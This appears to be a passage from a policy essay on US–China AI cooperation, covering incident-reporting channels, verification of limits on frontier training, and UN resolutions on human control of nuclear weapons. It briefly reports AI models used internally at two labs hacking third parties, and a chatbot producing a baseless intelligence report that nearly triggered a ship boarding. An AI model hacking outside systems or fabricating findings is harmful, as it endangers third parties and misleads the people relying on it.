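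Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear abilities can involve secret information, and that a rival could plant a back door in jointly built tools. They consider research on verification and shared protocols better suited to cooperation. Both would also be useful if the two countries later decided to set limits.

A promise about automated AI research would come closest to the Lima wording. A sentence that only combined Bessent's and Xi's general calls for human control would be easy to agree on but would bind nobody. A better one would require a named person to approve each new frontier model before its training starts. Training takes weeks or months, so requiring approval need not add much delay. But if AI systems had designed the new model and written its safety assessment, the person might approve it without being able to judge it. Automation bias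 creates the same weakness in nuclear warning.

### A sentence about accidents

Incident reporting is the strongest candidate. The two governments have agreed on a channel for it but have not publicly agreed on a threshold for using that channel. A one-sentence commitment could read: "Each government will promptly warn the other if an AI system developed or operated in its country appears to be outside human control and could seriously harm the other country, even if officials do not yet know the cause."

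The last clause allows for early warnings, and the word "will" makes the sentence firmer than the Lima statement. A non-binding memorandum could add examples, contact details and a notice period for withdrawal.

Logogram argues against relying on existing lines. The two militaries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too long if software is spreading between networks. Calls on the older hotline between the capitals went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the 2001 aircraft collision. Logogram proposes that civilian agencies run the new channel because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political crisis. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's foreign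 ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

One weak point in the draft sentence is that a company would usually notice an accident before its government did. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked third parties, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If a company reported such an event a week late, its government could honestly claim to have kept the promise. Logogram concedes that incident reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but would open the channel anyway because waiting for good domestic systems could take too long.

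The words "developed or operated" are also a problem. If a criminal in a third country modified a Chinese open model and lost control of it, China would have developed the system but might know nothing about the incident. But if "developed" were removed, neither government would have to warn the other about a model that one of its companies had built and another country was running.

A government might also stay silent if one of its own spying tools went out of control, because a warning would expose the operation, or it could launch a deliberate attack and report it as an accident. An incident channel cannot prevent either, so a government that receives a warning has reason to use the information without taking it as proof of innocence.

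The two sides may disagree about what "seriously" means. Huxiu reports that they have not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and that China insists on reciprocity so that the United States cannot set the threshold alone.

Finally, the sentence would not cover the most alarming incident Huxiu describes. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the matter.

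This system gave a wrong answer and people acted on it, but it was not outside human control in the usual sense. If the boarding had gone ahead, the draft sentence would not have required the United States to explain what had happened. Adding "or has caused a serious mistake" would cover the ship incident, but a military would then have to admit how it uses AI in its intelligence work. The timing is weak evidence for the link Huxiu suggests between this incident and the new channel. Officials met two days after CNN published the story, but they had been planning AI talks since at least July.

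### Checking a limit on training

A limit on training, at the other end of the list, would change the most and be the hardest to agree on. But it would be easier to verify than the Lima promise, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, while human control of a nuclear decision leaves little for an outsider to inspect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft of such a treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic calculations a computer performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴,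 and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models.

The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. If each performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could pass the lower threshold and break the monitoring rule in about a week. Passing the upper threshold and breaking the ban would take about two years, or less with more chips.

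*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could enforce a limit of this kind. They would first find the chips by tracking them from the few factories that make them and counting those already in data centres. Next they would exclude facilities that could not carry out a large training run. At the remaining sites, operators would record what every chip had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both countries trusted. The aim is to show that the chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden run.

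That last step is harder when the limit is low. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 such chips running all year, or 87.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95% of those hours, the other 5% could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times the proposed limit. To rule out a single forbidden run, they would have to verify about 99.7% of the hours. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70% would be enough. This method is therefore hardest to apply to the low limits that safety campaigners prefer.

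Inspectors could also restrict how much data passes between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections internally but only a slow one to the outside. It could answer users' questions, which requires little data to move in or out, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology and physical access to the site. They also describe a secure processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and show whether the chip was doing its declared work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

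As of November 2024, physical inspections could start immediately, but most of the other methods needed years of research. Some of that work may have advanced since. Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political support and some cooperation from the country under inspection, which is much more than the Lima statement needed.

Checking what a model can do is a separate problem. A country could show inspectors a weak model and use a stronger one. Secure hardware could in principle confirm that the inspected model is the one in use without revealing its weights, but existing chips may not withstand tampering by a state. Even if the hardware worked, the inspectors' tests might miss a dangerous ability.

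Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in about two years (3² = 9). This is why Finke does not expect a cap on computing to stop progress. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. No satellite or chip registry can show what a small group of researchers has worked out, so this part of the draft looks much harder to verify than the limit on computing.

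### The case for small steps

As Lonergan points out, the new dialogue and channel do not limit either country's AI innovation or change the balance of power, which is why two rivals can accept them. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis.

In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe an April 2026 visit to Shanghai and Beijing, where they discussed the risk that advanced AI systems will become too capable for people to oversee and correct. They found enough common ground for structured talks. They think working together on that risk "is not a concession". They went to China to make that case and chose whom to speak to, so their optimism is only modest evidence about the Chinese government.

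Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground more systematically, by coding 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need to tell users how a system works. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. They also show what each country regards as a risk, and it is easier to agree on risks than on what each country would give up to reduce them.

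Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is the most developed version of this approach. Each country would make its systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange methods and information. Officials would not need to trust each other's promises. After hours of technical discussion, they could usually tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus.

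MacCarthy and Schonander use the Lima statement as a model for the US–China dialogue on AI. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made human control conditional on the other's restraint. They want the AI dialogue to work the same way, without bargaining or discussion of export controls. They also want both sides to send technical experts. At Geneva in 2024, they write, the United States sent specialists and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade.

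The comparison with Lima also shows the limit of the approach. A country that tests its models for dangerous abilities benefits even if its rival does not, but a country that unilaterally stopped training larger models would fall behind. Parallel action can therefore deliver testing but probably not a halt to training larger models, even if the talks improve. Sheehan admits that the approach "might well prove insufficient" if the technology develops in certain ways.

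Others who favour talks already want to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, the consultant who criticized the chip controls, as proposing "red lines" for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the September dialogue to discuss slowing frontier AI development. It proposed five results, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on pacing. The texts the governments published in September include the emergency line but do not mention pacing.

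### The case for a verified treaty

Scher and colleagues think measures like these would leave the main danger in place. Nobody yet knows how to make a system far smarter than people reliably do what they intend, so the draft would postpone building one, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would far exceed the risk governments accept from nuclear power or other hazardous industries. Someone who thinks the chance is much smaller, or that researchers can solve the problem while development continues, has less reason to support a halt.

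They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement would have to rely on checks and penalties, because trust would not be enough. Waiting also makes checking harder, because chips spread, more companies learn to make them, and AI speeds up its own development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips had only one to three companies. China's efforts to build its own supply will reduce that concentration.

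The draft treaty has serious drawbacks, which its authors acknowledge. People would lose the benefits of better AI, inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their plan builds up to the full agreement in stages, so they do not reject early steps, but they differ from Sheehan on what those steps are for. An incident channel that prevented a misunderstanding would be a success for Sheehan even if it never led to inspections, but without inspections it would do little for anyone who expects superintelligence to be fatal.

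Belfield imagined a slower route through domestic rules, an international agency and controls on who may buy advanced chips. The plan also included a separate joint AI project between the United States and its allies, which left agreements with adversaries until its last phase. Belfield expected these institutions to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did. That seems too slow for a technology in which a seven-month lead counts as large.

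Governments would also want to know how a limit would end. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole arrangement once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development could safely resume. Each country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances. Without shared control over each other's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a treaty would share one of the Lima statement's weaknesses, though a violator would be more likely to get caught.

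### Why either rival might refuse

Sceptics can cite statements by the officials who would have to negotiate. On 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks, but that would leave the decisions with companies that are racing each other.

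In late August or early September, a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out two principles that observers took as Beijing's own terms for the September talks. It said that the two sides must separate genuine threats from technological competition, and that the United States must first show that its rules bind its own companies, for example by submitting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress replies that Washington already restricts some American models more than Chinese ones. This may be true, but the US government has kept much of its framework for those restrictions secret, so China has little reason to believe it.

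Even two willing governments would struggle to find a limit that favored neither side. If both froze their best models on the same day, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States indefinitely. If both instead accepted the same ceiling on training, China could catch up and the United States would lose its lead. A compromise might let China continue for some months after the United States stopped, but both sides would have to agree on the size of the gap, and the available measures give different estimates.

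Some Chinese experts are open to going further than talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, refers to growing recognition that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Xiao wants the two governments to start with emergency contact points and to develop shared expectations for testing before release. He also asks both to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and acknowledges that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for it. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Logogram. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Thorbecke writes that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

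None of this shows that China would limit its own AI training, because Xi's calls for human control are compatible with building systems as fast as possible. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for more modest cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but name mistrust and competition as the obstacles.

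### What would change the argument

The best evidence for small steps would be a warning that embarrassed the government sending it, particularly during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. Until that happens, the two countries could run unannounced drills and record how long a technical expert took to answer. They could also check whether each round of talks settled something new, such as a list of reportable incidents. If two years of regular meetings produced only dates for more meetings, supporters would have to explain what purpose the talks served.

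The most useful evidence for a treaty would come from a trial in which each country let the other count the chips in one civilian data centre and check a week of records. A successful trial would show that inspectors could do this without stealing secrets, though not that they could do the harder job of finding hidden chips. A serious accident that officials had no means of stopping would also strengthen the case for limits. But if researchers learned to train dangerous systems on small numbers of ordinary chips, the main method of checking would fail, and the case for this particular treaty would be much weaker.

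The sceptics claim that neither government would accept limits even if it could check them. To test this, one government would have to make a specific offer, such as a six-month ceiling on the largest training runs with inspections on both sides. There is no public sign that either has done so. Bessent's prediction that China would refuse may be correct, but an actual refusal would be much better evidence than a prediction by the side that does not want to pause. It would also be informative if China accepted and Washington then withdrew the offer.

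## Bringing in other states

Only the United States and China have made the Lima promise to each other, but seven other states also have nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to bring them in by adopting a resolution that took note of Biden and Xi's affirmation and urged "other similar explicit declarations". The United States voted against the resolution and China abstained.

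### What the resolution asked for

Mexico led the drafting of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as the text's first sponsors in the UN General Assembly. None of the six has nuclear weapons. The text "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It therefore covers the warning and transmission systems that the Lima sentence leaves out. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI could not start a decision on nuclear use by itself. It also asks them to tell other governments how they carry out those policies, as far as their security allows.

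The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. In November 2026 Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative and described it as covering all weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*).

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states voted in favour, as RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* notes.

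| State | Vote | Position on human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | No | Promise it for informing and executing decisions as well |
| China | Abstained | Affirmed it in Lima |
| Russia | No | Not known to have made a similar promise |
| India | Abstained | Supports the principle |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Said the text covered too few of the risks |
| Israel | No | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
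| North Korea | No | Its law provides for an "automatic" strike |

Russia matters most, because its arsenal is about as large as the American one and it inherited the Soviet dead hand. It said that the Assembly should not discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. The other governments could test this objection to the forum. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held their own meetings since 2009, and any of them could propose the Lima sentence there. If Russia still refused, its real objection would be to the promise itself. Sullivan's account of Russian resistance to similar language elsewhere suggests it might well refuse.

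North Korea's position is more alarming. A 2022 law requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Outsiders cannot tell whether this means that officers have standing orders to fire, which would still leave the decision to people, or that a machine would launch the strike.

India looks like the easiest state to add. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds that India, in its 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, shared the resolution's view that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

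### Why supporters of the principle voted no

Britain, France and the United States said the resolution did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. They were right about the text, which mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament but not to catch a false alarm. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

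One missing paragraph probably does not explain all the opposition. The resolution refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons five times in two pages, and the nuclear-armed states have no plans to eliminate theirs soon. It also calls for information about how they carry out their policies, the kind of request that seems to have worried China in 2022. A government could accept human control and still dislike the rest of the resolution. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states also want to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

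Mexico had already softened the draft to win over the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt voted for it but complained that the text had given up much of its ambition and that those states "still elected to turn their back". Sponsors can evidently weaken a text and still not get the votes they wanted.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a much broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia also opposed that resolution, but Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The American delegation said it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. So Washington objected partly to UN rules on AI in general, whereas London and Paris seem to have objected to the narrower resolution itself.

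The narrow resolution did worse than the broad one, which complicates the earlier finding that narrow subjects are easier to agree on. Two leaders can choose a narrow subject that suits them both. In the Assembly, however, a resolution on nuclear command calls for action from only nine states, which know that the other 184 will always outnumber them.

### The two nuclear treaties in 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their five-yearly review in New York in April and May 2026, and human control of nuclear weapons came up at least in national statements. The Trump administration made its statement on keeping a human in the loop five months after voting against the resolution, so the United States did roughly what the resolution asked, in a forum it preferred. But the review did not lead to negotiations, and the Arms Control Association found none under way in July.

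The other treaty bans nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, its 75 participating countries called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the treaty, argued that it influenced them anyway. She cited Britain's newly opened inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expanded compensation for victims of French tests. The timing is consistent with her argument, but both countries were dealing with old claims from their own citizens or former test sites. Changing how they command their weapons would be a much larger concession.

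### Two earlier promises that spread

Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence on nuclear war took 36 years to spread from two countries to five. Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated it in June 2021, and Putin and Xi did so later that month. In January 2022, Britain and France joined the other three in a statement that repeated it again. The five also reaffirmed that they were not aiming nuclear weapons at each other or at anyone else, which extended the targeting promises of the 1990s. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not part of the statement.

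It is hard to show that the additional signatures led to any restraint. Russia made threats over Ukraine soon afterward, and in November 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes. The United States told the UN committee in 2025 that disarmament did not lack "conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

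The sentence did give other governments wording they could use. According to the White House, Biden and Xi repeated it in Bali in November 2022 and opposed any use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. China's readout left that out. The sentence therefore let China distance itself from Russia's threats in words Russia had also endorsed, though nobody can show that this affected Putin's decisions.

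The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft spread much faster. Britain got the same commitment from China in October 2015, a month after Obama did. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, agreed at their summit in Turkey that no country should use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' advantage.

Obama and Xi's promise on commercial cyber theft did not become a UN norm, although people often mention it alongside the UN norms. A group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, had finished a list of eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace in July 2015, before the two leaders made their promise. None of the eleven bans commercial theft. The General Assembly endorsed the list that December.

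Wider adoption of the theft promise did not stop the hacking. After the American charges of 2018, Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking broke China's promises to Britain and to the G20. China now faced complaints from several governments about the same conduct, which was a gain, but one that depended on investigators finding the intrusions. A breach of the Lima promise would be much harder to find, no matter how many states had joined.

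It also matters which states join. Suppose seven nuclear-armed states each have a 1% chance of automating their launch decisions, the other two each have a 10% chance, and a promise cuts any state's risk by a quarter. If all seven promised, the expected number of automated forces would fall by about 0.018 (7 × 0.01 × 0.25). A promise from just one of the riskier states would reduce it by 0.025. Britain and France would be easy to recruit, but their promises would barely reduce the risk. The calculation may overstate the value of promises from the riskier states, however, because a government that is tempted to automate may also be more willing to promise and cheat.

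Other pairs of rivals could also make the promise separately. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. They later agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. Each country's missiles would reach the other in only minutes, so each has more to fear from the other's warning software than from China's or America's. They could copy the Lima sentence without asking any other state or accepting a text on disarmament.

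### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to start with a larger group. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
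- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

The central principle should be easy to agree on, since Xi said almost the same thing in Shenzhen, but the guardrails are harder. The second guardrail could build on the incident channel Washington and Beijing have announced. The third would have outsiders examine American and Chinese companies, and Trump has rejected global rules that might constrain them. The G20 decides by consensus, so any member could reduce the compact to its central principle. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI*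 (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. That claim is weaker because Britain voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command and because, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports, it is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own. Other governments may ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not yet written into such a law.

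The announcement does not mention nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, including Russia and India, so Britain could try to add the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons to the compact. But Russia could hold up the whole compact over that clause. The United States took the nuclear clause out of its 2023 declaration on military AI to avoid a similar problem. A separate statement in Manchester, open to any leader who wanted to join, would be safer.

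### Who sets the terms

Supporters of starting with two states can point out that the Assembly used the Lima statement as a model, and that the five-power statement also began as a sentence agreed by two leaders. The states that must keep a promise have the best claim to write it, since a text they reject will not change what they do. Russia made a similar argument in 2025, but about the nuclear-weapon states as a group.

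Critics reply that the strongest countries then write rules that suit themselves. The cyber promise is a good example. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that American agencies had spied on Brazil's president and state oil company, and Brazil and Germany took the issue of surveillance to the UN. Two years later the United States and China, which both spied on a large scale, left political spying out of their promise. The G20, which includes Brazil and Germany, adopted a rule that also left it out.

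If the Lima sentence became the world standard, it could displace the Assembly's broader demand in the same way. States without nuclear weapons would have had no say in the weaker wording, though they would suffer from a nuclear war. South Africa called it "unjustifiable" that countries which have given up these weapons should bear the consequences of their use, in a speech quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states were absent from seven major initiatives on governing AI in general.

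There is less evidence that two-state deals draw effort away from open forums. In the two years after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It also approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). In June 2026 governments held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The United States has resisted much of this work, but its objections to UN rules on AI would probably be the same without the Lima meeting.

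Open forums have their own power politics, and a text that wins many supporters there can still serve one government's quarrel with another. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes. North Korea and Belarus were among the co-sponsors. A Russian diplomat told the newspaper Kommersant that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free of the "diktat" of certain states and corporations.

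The more a two-state deal requires of other countries, the more it should need their consent. The Lima statement requires nothing of Mexico, so Mexico's fair complaint is that the promise is too weak and that nobody reports on it. Washington and Beijing could answer part of that complaint by giving the General Assembly a short yearly account of what they have done to keep humans in control. By contrast, a deal on frontier AI that restricted which models or chips other countries could buy would subject those countries to limits they had no part in setting.
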